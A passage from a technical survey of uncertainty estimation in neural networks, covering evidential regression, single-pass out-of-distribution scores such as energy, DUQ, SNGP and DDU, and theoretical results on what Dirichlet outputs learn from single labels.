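Meinert and colleagues suggest using the width of the Student-t distribution as the aleatoric estimate and 1/√ν as the epistemic one. On the cubic curve, the width gave roughly the right noise level, but on the depth task, 1/√ν was less helpful than the original estimate. They also divide the error in the penalty by the width, so that noisy regions don't automatically lose evidence. They tested a related loss on artificial data where the noise was ten times larger on one side of a narrow peak than on the other. With the original penalty, the epistemic estimate was lopsided because it included some of the noise. The related loss made it symmetric.

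Meinert and Lavin's earlier proposal removes the surplus parameter by setting 2α = rν, where r is a chosen constant. The likelihood then determines all the outputs, so the penalty is no longer needed. But ν now depends on how heavy the tails of the data are, which takes a large sample to estimate and doesn't measure ignorance. Suppose the noise follows a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom. A perfect fit has α = 2 and, with r = 1, ν = 4. The epistemic variance then stays at a quarter of the aleatoric variance even with unlimited data, when it should vanish.

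Ye, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression*, address a different problem, similar to the zero-evidence region that Pandey and Yu found in classification. When α is close to 1, both uncertainties are very large, and the slope of the function that keeps α above 1 is almost zero, so training can hardly change α. They add a loss term that raises α in proportion to the prediction error. This term directly opposes the original penalty, which lowers α in proportion to the same error. Their proof concerns α, and the loss can still correct the prediction γ, although they describe the network as unable to learn from examples where α is close to 1.

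### Tests against ensembles in the sciences

Scientists have widely adopted the method because they run many of their models millions of times, and doing that with an ensemble takes a lot of computation. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (Dai, Adhikari and Wen, 2024) cites the method's use in screening molecules for new antibiotics.

The aleatoric estimate is easier to check than the epistemic one, because researchers can add a known amount of noise to the data. In *DeepUQ*, Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024) did this with straight lines and simulated galaxy images, using Meinert and colleagues' revised penalty and aleatoric formula. They counted an estimate as calibrated if the true noise level lay within one standard deviation of the average estimate. An ensemble of ten networks was calibrated in seven of twelve experiments, and evidential regression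 in two. Both methods gave higher estimates when the noise was higher, but evidential regression tended to overestimate low noise and underestimate medium and high noise.

In a particle physics study, *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gap between ensembles and evidential regression. They trained networks to replace slow calculations of scattering amplitudes, which determine how likely a collision is to produce particular particles, and added noise of 0.1%, 1% or 10% to the targets within a narrow energy band. An ensemble recovered the size and edges of the noisy band almost perfectly at all three levels. Evidential regression with the constraint 2α = ν did so at 1% and 10% but blurred the edges at 0.1%. Using the original penalty instead of the constraint gave significantly worse results.

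Without added noise, both evidential versions had an average relative error of about 0.003%, and their aleatoric estimates were well calibrated. The epistemic estimates were much smaller than the actual errors, whereas on the cubic curve the epistemic share had been far too large. Bahl and colleagues note that Bayesian networks show the same behaviour on this task, so the evidential loss may not be the only cause.

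Evidential regression did best in a materials science application from November 2026. In *EPIC*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) predict the energy of crystals and the forces on their atoms, which otherwise require slow quantum-mechanical calculations. Their network outputs a normal-inverse-gamma distribution for the energy. They compared it with an ensemble of five on 79,020 crystal structures. They measured how well each method's uncertainty ranked the errors and picked out the largest 5%.

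| | Evidential | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, rank correlation with error | 0.459 | 0.412 |
| Energy, AUROC for the largest errors | 0.891 | 0.722 |
| Forces, rank correlation with error | 0.660 | 0.746 |
| Forces, AUROC for the largest errors | 0.883 | 0.887 |
| Time per structure (milliseconds) | 3.84 | 17.82 |

The single network was clearly better at finding bad energy predictions and nearly as good at finding the worst force predictions, with about a fifth of the computation. For the force scores, though, Su and colleagues combine the evidential output with a measure of how strongly the network's internal features respond when an atom moves.

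For energy, the AUROC in the table uses only the epistemic estimate, while the rank correlation uses the sum of the epistemic and aleatoric variances, which the likelihood can determine. The epistemic estimate alone had a rank correlation of 0.443 with the error, and the aleatoric estimate alone had 0.432. The two therefore rank the structures about equally well, and separating them does little to help find errors.

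Ranking predictions well by uncertainty also doesn't guarantee usable error bars. Su and colleagues had to multiply the raw force uncertainties by nearly 50 before their 95% intervals contained about 96% of the true values. In *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), a standard evidential network's 90% intervals contained only 41% to 81% of the true values, depending on the dataset. An ensemble of five was substantially more accurate on the study's large datasets but required five times the computation.

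## Single-pass uncertainty scores: energy, DUQ, SNGP and DDU

A second-order distribution may be unnecessary if the goal is only to flag unfamiliar inputs. Several methods keep something close to an ordinary classifier and compute a separate uncertainty score in the same forward pass. The simplest uses only the logits. The others measure how far an input lies from the training data in feature space, where an input's coordinates are the outputs of the network's last hidden layer.

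### The energy score

Softmax discards the overall size of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, turn that discarded information into a score:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Logits of (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10) both give probabilities of 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107, but their energies are −2.24 and −12.24. Low energy is supposed to mean that the input is familiar. If we treat $e^{z_k}$ as a concentration parameter, as Malinin and Gales did, the energy is −ln S, the negative logarithm of an ordinary softmax network's strength.

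The energy also explains a weakness of softmax confidence. The logarithm of the highest probability equals $E(x) + z_{\max}$, where $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher largest logit, and these differences partly cancel in the sum. In one example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 image a confidence of 1.00 and an image of a house number 0.99, although their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

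Cross-entropy doesn't constrain S, but Liu and colleagues argue that the energy is still informative because training lowers it for the training inputs, so that it tracks how common such inputs are. Training does push the energy down for examples that the network already classifies correctly. A small gradient step on the logits changes the energy in proportion to $\sum_k p_k^2 - p_y$, which can't be positive when the labelled class has the highest probability. The claim that the energy therefore tracks how common inputs are is less well supported. Adding the same constant to all the logits changes the energy but not the cross-entropy, so nothing in the loss ties the energy to the density of the data.

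A network can also train on the energy directly, given some OOD examples. The loss adds two penalties to the cross-entropy:

$$L = -\ln p_y + \lambda\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\bigl[\max(0,\,E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\bigl[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}} - E(x))^2\bigr]\Bigr)$$

The best margins for CIFAR-10 were energies of −23 for ordinary images and −5 for OOD images, with λ = 0.1. If the two images above appeared in training, the penalty before multiplying by λ would be 11.81² = 139 for the CIFAR-10 image and 2.11² = 4.5 for the house number. Both penalties reach zero once the ordinary image's energy falls to −23 and the OOD image's rises to −5. These margins correspond to Dirichlet strengths S of about 10 billion and 148, so the loss trains S explicitly, as evidential losses also do in a different way.

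For OOD training data, Liu and colleagues used a large collection of small web images with everything that appears in CIFAR removed. They compared the result with outlier exposure, which uses the same images but trains the softmax towards equal probabilities on them. The table gives the share of OOD images wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary ones, averaged over six OOD datasets. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from those of the nearest class, allowing for their spread in each direction.

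| Method | Trains on OOD images | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | No | 51.0 | 80.4 |
| Energy | No | 33.0 | 73.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 37.1 | 54.0 |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 8.5 | 58.1 |
| Energy training | Yes | 3.3 | 47.6 |

Without OOD training, the gain from energy is smaller than it looks in the CIFAR-10 column. The average AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and for house numbers it fell from 0.919 to 0.910. Energy training did much better, but like Prior Networks, it depends on chosen OOD data. On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance beat energy training on three of the six datasets, although that method also has settings to tune, sometimes with extra data. Liu and colleagues didn't compare either version of energy with a deep ensemble.

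### Feature collapse and two remedies

Distances in feature space are useful only if the network maps unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones, and classification training doesn't ensure this. The network can instead place OOD inputs among the training data, a failure called feature collapse, which Shen and colleagues observed in a Posterior Network.

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, explain the cause with a toy problem. Each input has two measurements, both usually within a few units of zero, and only the sign of the first determines the class. The best classifier ignores the second measurement, so it treats (1, 1000) exactly like (1, 0), even though the training data contained nothing like (1, 1000). Whether this is a mistake depends on what the second measurement means, which can't be determined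 from the labels alone. A doctor would want to know about a very abnormal blood value, but if the measurement is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it.

One remedy is a gradient penalty, which makes the network's output respond to changes in its input. If g(x) is the output in question, the two-sided version is

$$\lambda\,\bigl(\lVert\nabla_x\, g(x)\rVert^2 - 1\bigr)^2$$

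DUQ's two-sided gradient penalty penalises gradients that are too large, which would make the output jumpy, and gradients that are too small. Penalising only large gradients wouldn't prevent collapse, because a function that maps every input to the same point would incur no penalty. The two-sided penalty controls how the output changes in the direction of the gradient but doesn't constrain changes in other directions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of why it works speculative.

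Spectral normalisation, the other remedy, limits how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. It relies on residual blocks, which most modern image and language networks contain. A residual block computes x + g(x), adding a correction g(x) to its input. Suppose that, for any two inputs, the correction differs by at most α times the distance between them, with α below 1. Then the block's outputs are between 1 − α and 1 + α times as far apart as the inputs, so two different inputs can't produce the same output.

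To enforce the limit, the training procedure estimates each weight matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If the estimate $\hat\lambda$ exceeds a chosen bound c, the procedure multiplies the matrix by $c/\hat\lambda$. This takes much less computation than computing gradients with respect to the input. But the guarantee is loose. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, distances can still shrink by a factor of about 1,000 or grow by a factor of 58. The guarantee also assumes that the features have as many dimensions as the input, which is not true of real image classifiers. A very strict bound leaves the network too little freedom to learn, so in practice c has to be tuned.

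### DUQ: distance to a class centroid

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), the method that van Amersfoort and colleagues built around the gradient penalty, replaces the softmax with distances. It works as follows:

1. A standard network computes a feature vector f(x).
2. For each class c, a learned matrix $W_c$ maps the features to a vector of length n, which DUQ compares with the class's centroid $e_c$, a running average of the vectors for training examples of that class.
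3. The distance becomes a score between 0 and 1:

$$K_c = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c f(x) - e_c\rVert^2}{2 n \sigma^2}\right)$$

4. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and a low highest score means high uncertainty.

With σ = 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, an average squared distance of 0.01 per coordinate gives a score of 0.61, and 0.04 gives 0.14. Unlike softmax probabilities, the scores don't have to sum to one, so all of them can be close to zero when no class fits. Training uses a separate binary cross-entropy loss for each class, which raises the score of the labelled class and lowers the others. The gradient penalty applies to the sum of the scores.

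DUQ gives a single uncertainty score, so an image halfway between two centroids can score the same as an image far from all of them. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had no formal way to tell the two cases apart.

When trained on pictures of clothing and tested with handwritten digits as OOD images, DUQ had an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.861 for an ensemble of five softmax networks. When trained on CIFAR-10 with house numbers as OOD images, the ensemble did slightly better, at 0.933 against 0.927, and it also classified more accurately, at 95.2% against 93.2%. Without the penalty, DUQ's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.861, below the 0.906 of a single softmax network. On clothing, the penalty made almost no difference, and giving it a large weight made the result worse.

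At test time, DUQ took about 25% longer than one softmax network and a quarter as long as the ensemble. Training it with the penalty, however, took almost as long as training the ensemble. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 103 seconds, compared with 105 for all five ensemble members and 27 for DUQ without the penalty.

### SNGP: a Gaussian process as the output layer

An ordinary classifier's confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between classes, so it can be extremely confident about an input that is also very far from all the training data. Averaging several such networks doesn't necessarily help. On a two-dimensional test with two interlocking crescents, the members of an ensemble all learned nearly the same boundary, so the ensemble was uncertain along that boundary and confident everywhere else.

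Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, give a theoretical reason to want something else. (The first author is Jeremiah Liu, not the Weitang Liu of the energy score.) Suppose labels outside the training domain could follow any distribution at all, including the one that hurts the model most. Under the Brier score, the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss is then

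$$p(y \mid x) = P(\text{in})\,p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) + P(\text{out})\,\frac{1}{K}$$

where P(in) and P(out) are the probabilities that an input comes from inside or outside the domain. The model should trust what it learned inside the domain and give equal probabilities outside it, which requires some sense of distance from the training data. The worst case is a pessimistic assumption. A pickup truck is OOD for a network trained on CIFAR-10, but "truck" is still a better answer than equal probabilities for all ten classes.

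Their method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. With a suitable measure of similarity, a Gaussian process is uncertain about a function's value wherever there are no training points nearby. An exact version would need a matrix with a row and a column for every training example, so SNGP approximates it:

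1. The network computes features h(x), with spectral normalisation in its hidden layers.
2. A fixed random layer turns them into D = 1,024 waves, $\phi(x) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(W h(x) + b)$. The products of these waves approximate a similarity that fades with distance in feature space.
3. Learned weights β turn the waves into logits, $\phi(x)^\top\beta$. Ordinary gradient descent trains these weights together with the rest of the network.
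4. In the last pass through the training data, the method adds up a matrix that records where the data lie. For two classes,

$$\Sigma^{-1} = I + \sum_{i} p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$$

5. For a new input, the logit has a variance of $v(x) = \phi(x)^\top \Sigma\,\phi(x)$.

The variance depends on how many training examples are nearby and on how close their predicted probabilities are to 0 or 1. Suppose φ(x) has length 1 and the training set contains 40 examples with exactly the same φ, each with a predicted probability of 0.5. They raise the corresponding entry of the matrix from 1 to 11, so the variance falls from 1 to 0.09. If each had a predicted probability of 0.99 instead, the variance would fall only to 0.72.

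The last step uses the variance to soften the prediction. One can draw random logits and average the resulting probabilities, or use an approximation that divides the logit by a factor that grows with the variance:

$$z' = \frac{z}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,v(x)}}$$

In a two-class problem, a logit of 3 corresponds to a probability of 0.95. With a variance of 10, the divisor is √4.93 = 2.22, so the logit becomes 1.35 and the probability falls to 0.79. With a variance of 0.1, the logit becomes 2.94 and the probability stays at 0.95. The formula is temperature scaling with a different temperature for every input, which addresses a limitation of ordinary temperature scaling, that it uses the same temperature for familiar and unusual inputs.

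In the 2020 comparison, a single SNGP model took 6.25 milliseconds per image, a plain network took 3.91 and an ensemble of ten networks took 38.10. SNGP was better at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images, with an AUPR of 0.990 on house numbers and 0.905 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.964 and 0.888 for the ensemble. The ensemble was more accurate (96.6% against 95.9%) and better calibrated on clean images. For OOD detection, Liu and colleagues used the uncertainty score from Sensoy and colleagues' EDL, which worked better for SNGP than softmax confidence.

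A longer version, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), scales the variance by a factor fitted on held-out data and repeats the tests using softmax confidence as the score. These are its CIFAR-10 results:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error on corrupted images (%) | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
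| Softmax | 95.8 | 15.3 | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 96.0 | 15.0 | 0.945 | 0.894 |
| Gaussian process only | 95.8 | 10.0 | 0.964 | 0.902 |
| SNGP | 95.7 | 9.9 | 0.960 | 0.902 |
| Ensemble of ten | 96.4 | 9.2 | 0.947 | 0.914 |
| Ensemble of SNGPs | 96.4 | 4.2 | 0.967 | 0.920 |

The ensemble now beats SNGP on the harder OOD set. Spectral normalisation gives no visible improvement here, with or without the Gaussian process, although in theory distances in feature space are meaningless without it. In 2020 it had appeared to halve the calibration error on corrupted images. It did help on a language task, in which a network sorted chatbot requests into 150 types and had to detect requests of other types. SNGP had an AUROC of 0.969 on this task, compared with 0.964 for the ensemble and 0.941 for the Gaussian process alone.

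The last row may be the most useful. An ensemble adds uncertainty where its members disagree, mostly near class boundaries, whereas SNGP adds it far from the training data. Combining the two cut the calibration error on corrupted images by more than half.

### The same noise with a different meaning

Heteroscedastic output layers also put a normal distribution on the logits, but they use it to model label noise. (Heteroscedastic means that the amount of noise varies from input to input.) Collier, Mustafa and colleagues introduced this version for large image datasets in *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification* (2021). The network outputs a mean μ(x) and a covariance matrix Σ(x) for the logits, and the prediction averages the softmax over the noise:

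$$p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu(x),\,\Sigma(x))}\bigl[\text{softmax}(z/\tau)_y\bigr]$$

where τ is a temperature. The covariances let the noise in one logit depend on the noise in another, so the layer can represent the fact that annotators often confuse two particular breeds of dog. For 1,000 classes a full covariance matrix has a million entries, so the layer outputs a compressed form of it.

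SNGP computes its variance from the positions of the training data, and more data in a region reduces it. This variance is meant to represent epistemic uncertainty. A heteroscedastic layer learns its variance from the labels to represent aleatoric uncertainty, and more data should only make the estimate more accurate. Both variances have the same effect on the output. For example, a logit of 3 with a variance of 10 gives a probability of about 0.79 in either case. A logit of 1.35 with no noise gives the same probability, so in a two-class problem you can't tell from the labels how much of the uncertainty belongs in the variance.

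*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared such estimates with disagreement between human annotators on ImageNet. It tested 18 methods, including three heteroscedastic ones, and nearly all had rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.46 with that disagreement. Modelling label noise explicitly gave no clear advantage.

### DDU: a density fitted after training

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, suspected that DUQ and SNGP owe their results mainly to well-behaved features and not to their special output layers. Their method, DDU, therefore keeps the ordinary softmax:

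1. Train a softmax classifier that has residual connections and spectral normalisation.
2. Run the training data through the finished network and fit one Gaussian to the features of each class, using their mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$.
3. For a new input with features h, compute the density $q(h) = \sum_c \frac{N_c}{N}\,\mathcal{N}(h;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$, where $N_c/N$ is the share of training examples in class c. Low density means high epistemic uncertainty.
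4. Use the entropy of the softmax output as the aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose the features have one dimension and two equally common classes form Gaussians centred at −1 and 1, both with standard deviation 1. At 0, a perfect classifier gives each class a probability of one half, and the density is 0.24, about as high as anywhere, so the input is familiar but ambiguous. At 10, the classifier is practically certain of the second class, but the density is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. The prediction's low entropy is meaningless this far from the data, so one should check the density first and consult the entropy only if the density is normal.

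Posterior Networks also fit a density to the features of each class, but they convert it into pseudo-counts, so the density's magnitude affects the predicted probabilities. DDU uses density only to rank inputs, so it avoids the problem of pseudo-counts shrinking as dimensions are added, though users still have to choose a threshold from data.

Mukhoti and colleagues report that DDU outperformed the epistemic scores of DUQ and SNGP and matched deep ensembles on several OOD tests, including detecting house numbers after training on CIFAR-10 and unfamiliar objects after training on ImageNet. DDU needed no OOD examples for tuning.

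DDU did much worse in a later test by Mucsányi and colleagues, which measured how well methods distinguished clean ImageNet photographs from mildly corrupted ones. The corruptions had lowered accuracy by 27%. DDU came last, with an AUROC of 0.675. The Mahalanobis distance, which also relies on Gaussians in feature space, came first, but it had been trained on the same corruptions at the same intensity, and its lead disappeared at the next intensity. The corrupted photographs still showed familiar objects, whereas DDU's original tests used unfamiliar ones, and a score can do well on one task and badly on the other. DUQ was missing from the ImageNet tests because it ran into memory and stability problems with 1,000 classes.

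The same benchmark supports DDU's idea of taking the two uncertainties from separate sources. When Mucsányi and colleagues split the total uncertainty of second-order methods into expected entropy and mutual information, the two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 on ImageNet, so they ranked images in much the same order. The Mahalanobis distance and the uncertainty of a plain softmax network had a correlation of only 0.15.

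### Gradual shift and larger datasets

Most of these comparisons test whether a score can separate two distinct sets of images. In practice, inputs often drift gradually, as when a camera lens gets dirty, and a useful score should rise as errors do. Postels, Segù and colleagues tested this in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022), which compared single-pass methods under continuous shifts and extended them to semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. The methods scaled to segmentation and detected OOD inputs well, but their uncertainty was poorly calibrated under shift, so the size of a score wasn't a reliable guide to the risk of error.

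How serious this is seems to depend on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, Mucsányi and colleagues found that uncertainty scores got worse at identifying wrong predictions as corruption increased, roughly in step with accuracy. On ImageNet, accuracy fell below 25% at the highest intensity, but nearly every method still identified its errors almost as well as on clean images. They suggest this may be because ImageNet's training images are more varied. The methods also ranked differently on the two datasets, with a correlation of 0.5 or less on nine of the benchmark's 13 tasks. This weakens the original case for DUQ and SNGP, much of which relied on CIFAR-10 comparisons.

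Recent work has tried these scores on active learning, in which a model selects examples for people to label next. This task is closer to the definition of epistemic uncertainty than OOD detection is, because the score has to find inputs whose labels would improve the model. In November 2026, Hofman and colleagues reported that a single DUQ network performed nearly as well as ensembles on CIFAR-10. However, the most effective method was to choose the images with the smallest gap between the two highest class probabilities, which requires only a first-order distribution.

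## What Dirichlet outputs learn from single labels

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as a model is trained on more relevant data, but OOD tests don't check whether an uncertainty score does this. Several papers between 2022 and 2024 examined whether a Dirichlet output can acquire this property from ordinary training data, which has one label per input, and all concluded that it can't. Some of the early proofs contain errors. The sharpest result came from Shen and colleagues in 2024.

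### Why more data doesn't widen or narrow the Dirichlet

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, set two minimal conditions for a faithful second-order distribution. First, its expected uncertainty should never rise as the sample grows, and should fall at some point. Second, with unlimited data, it should concentrate entirely on the true class probabilities.

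Networks can learn first-order probabilities from labels because each label is a random draw from the true class probabilities. Learning a second-order distribution the same way would need probability vectors drawn from that distribution. Nobody can collect these, because each input has only one true vector of class probabilities. The second-order distribution represents the model's uncertainty about this vector, and Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning it requires a Bayesian prior.

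EDL and Posterior Networks instead average a first-order loss over the Dirichlet. On its own, this favors certainty. Suppose a coin has come up heads in 7 of 10 tosses, and compare three second-order distributions with mean 0.7. The expected cross-entropy is 0.664 for Beta(7,3) (a Beta distribution is a two-class Dirichlet), 0.616 for Beta(70,30) and 0.611 for a single point at 0.7. The single point has the lowest loss, and it would also have the lowest after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. The same holds for any convex loss, including the Brier score, because the loss at the mean is never higher than the average loss around it.

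The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from a flat Dirichlet. The penalty resembles a Bayesian prior, except that it applies to every training example instead of once, so the data don't gradually outweigh it. Doubling the data doubles both the total loss and the total penalty, and their balance stays the same. One could lower the penalty's weight as the dataset grows, but Bengs and colleagues point out that the designer would then be setting the uncertainty, rather than the model learning it.

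They also tried to prove that the penalty fails at both extremes. A large weight would prevent the distribution from ever shrinking to a point, and a small weight would make it a point from the start. Shen and colleagues found that both proofs wrongly treat the differential entropy of a single point as 0, when it is minus infinity. With the correct value, any positive penalty makes the loss infinite at a single point, so the claim about small weights is false. The claim about large weights still holds, and Shen and colleagues derive a stronger version of it using a different argument.

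In the 2022 paper, Bengs and colleagues minimised the penalised Brier score on simulated coin tosses and measured the remaining uncertainty in bits, on a scale where a flat distribution scores 9.97. With a fair coin and a penalty weight of 1, the uncertainty fell from 9.6 bits after 10 tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000, as it should for a faithful output. One penalty per toss would have kept it close to 9.97 throughout, whereas a single penalty for the whole sample gives the reported 3.2 bits at 100,000 tosses. The simulation therefore seems to show ordinary Bayesian learning, not the behaviour of the losses that people use to train networks.

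### No scoring rule for the spread

Perhaps the existing losses are just badly chosen. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any loss could do for second-order distributions what proper scoring rules do for first-order ones. Suppose a forecaster's belief about the class probabilities is the distribution Q, and the forecaster reports a possibly different distribution $\hat Q$. The expected loss is

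$$S(\hat Q, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[L(\hat Q, y)\bigr] = \sum_{y} \bar\pi_y\, L(\hat Q, y)$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the mean of Q. A strictly proper rule would make the honest report, $\hat Q = Q$, the only one with the lowest expected loss.

This is impossible because the belief Q enters the right-hand side only through its mean. A forecaster who believes Dir(1,1,1) and one who believes Dir(100,100,100) have the same expected loss for every report. They therefore have the same best reports, so no loss can make reporting their true belief the only best choice for both.

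In the January 2023 version of the paper, Bengs and colleagues make a stronger claim in their theorem, that a loss meeting either of two conditions can't even be proper. A loss is proper if no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one. They acknowledge that the two conditions don't cover every loss. One condition requires the loss to be almost continuous and to be lower exactly when the mean gives the label a higher probability. With two classes, the Brier score of the Dirichlet mean meets this condition, yet it is proper, because every report with the correct mean, including the honest one, achieves the lowest expected loss. That part of the theorem is therefore too strong as stated. The counterexample doesn't help evidential learning, however, because this loss gives the same score to Dir(1,1) and Dir(100,100).

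The argument applies to losses that compare a second-order distribution with a label. Shen and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out training a network to match a second-order distribution obtained some other way, as in ensemble distillation.

### A reference for the right spread

These arguments say what a faithful output should do as data accumulate, but not how wide it should be for a particular dataset. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose a standard. Imagine drawing many training sets of size N from the same source, training an ordinary first-order network on each, and recording every network's prediction for the input x. The distribution of these predictions is the reference:

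$$q_N(\pi \mid x) = P\bigl(\hat\pi_{D}(x) = \pi\bigr), \qquad D \sim P^N$$

where D is a random training set and $\hat\pi_D(x)$ is the prediction of the network trained on it.

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the prediction is the observed frequency of heads in N tosses, the reference distribution has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.21/N}$, which is 0.046 for 100 tosses and 0.0046 for 10,000. A Beta distribution with a mean of 0.7 and strength S has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.21/(S+1)}$, so the two match when S = N − 1. In this simple case, a faithful strength really would be a count of the relevant data.

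The reference depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimiser, so Jürgens and colleagues don't regard it as the one true epistemic uncertainty. Its spread also doesn't reflect any error that all the retrained networks share. But it is a definite target that anyone can approximate in a simulation.

They then compare this target with what the losses produce. A loss on the mean of the Dirichlet, such as the marginal likelihood, doesn't determine the spread. For class probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, Dir(7,2,1) and Dir(70,20,10) give the same loss. EDL requires every parameter to be at least 1, which sets a minimum strength, here 10, but no maximum. The normal-inverse-gamma distribution of deep evidential regression has the same problem. For counts, the loss does determine the second-order distribution, but by fitting how much the counts scatter, which again isn't a measure of ignorance.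 A loss averaged over the second-order distribution can be minimized by putting all the probability on a single point, as in the coin example.

For losses with a penalty, Jürgens and colleagues prove the weaker result that, for any source of data, there is some penalty weight and some input for which the output differs from the reference. This result doesn't rule out that a well-chosen weight could bring the output close to the reference. They describe the penalty as setting an uncertainty budget, a total amount of uncertainty over the training examples that depends on the penalty's weight.

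Their simulation tested whether a good penalty weight exists. The training inputs were numbers between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of a positive label varied smoothly between 0.5 and 0.9. They retrained a small first-order network on 100 fresh training sets to approximate the reference distribution, then trained second-order networks with the same hidden layers on sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. The averaged loss without a penalty gave extremely narrow distributions at every size. A penalty widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially for inputs between 0.5 and 1, where there were no training data. Varying the penalty weight from 0 to 0.5 didn't noticeably help.

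A further test used 40 networks trained on the same 1,000 examples, differing only in their random starting weights. With the averaged loss and no penalty, the Beta parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. With the loss on the mean, the parameters varied widely from run to run. A penalty reduced both problems, so it stabilises training even though it doesn't produce the right spread.

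### The shared optimum

Shen and colleagues replaced these partial results with an exact formula. It covers reverse-KL Prior Networks, Posterior Networks and belief matching, whose losses look different but have the same optimum.

Let q be the network's Dirichlet for an input with label y. Belief matching minimises the expected cross-entropy plus λ times the KL divergence from a prior $\text{Dir}(\alpha_0)$, which is normally flat. Dividing by λ and writing ν = 1/λ gives

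$$\nu\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[-\ln \pi_y\bigr] + \text{KL}\bigl[q\,\|\,\text{Dir}(\alpha_0)\bigr] = \text{KL}\bigl[q\,\|\,\text{Dir}(\alpha_0 + \nu\, \mathbf{e}_y)\bigr] + \text{const}$$

where $\mathbf{e}_y$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. The two sides match because multiplying a Dirichlet density by $\pi_y^{\nu}$ just adds ν to the parameter for class y. The right-hand side is the reverse-KL loss of a Prior Network with a sharp target for the labelled class. A Posterior Network's entropy bonus equals the KL penalty with a flat prior, up to a constant, so its loss has the same form.

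The next step is to average over the labels that an input x can have. As with reverse-KL Prior Networks, this gives a single Dirichlet target with averaged parameters. If η(x) is the vector of true class probabilities, the optimum is

$$\alpha^{*}(x) = \alpha_0 + \nu\,\eta(x), \qquad \nu = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

The optimum doesn't depend on the number of training examples. For example, suppose the prior is flat and an input's three classes have true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If λ is 0.01, then ν is 100 and the optimum is Dir(71,21,11). If λ is 0.1, then ν is 10 and the optimum is Dir(8,3,2).

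| λ | ν | Optimal Dirichlet | Strength S | Vacuity | Expected entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 8, 3, 2 | 13 | 0.231 | 0.854 | 0.0714 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 71, 21, 11 | 103 | 0.029 | 0.810 | 0.0096 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 7001, 2001, 1001 | 10,003 | 0.0003 | 0.802 | 0.0001 |

A Bayesian who started from a flat prior and saw 100 labels for this input, in these proportions, would also arrive at Dir(71,21,11). The network's optimal output for every input is therefore the posterior after seeing ν labels for that input, where the designer chooses ν. Common and rare inputs have the same strength, K + ν, as long as both belong to the training distribution.

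The expected entropy, which is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty, also depends on λ. The true class probabilities have an entropy of 0.802 nats, but with λ = 0.1 the network's expected entropy would be 0.854 nats even after unlimited training.

### What the formula assumes

The result describes the lowest possible expected loss. It assumes unlimited data, a network flexible enough to output any Dirichlet at any input, and training that finds the global optimum. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly.

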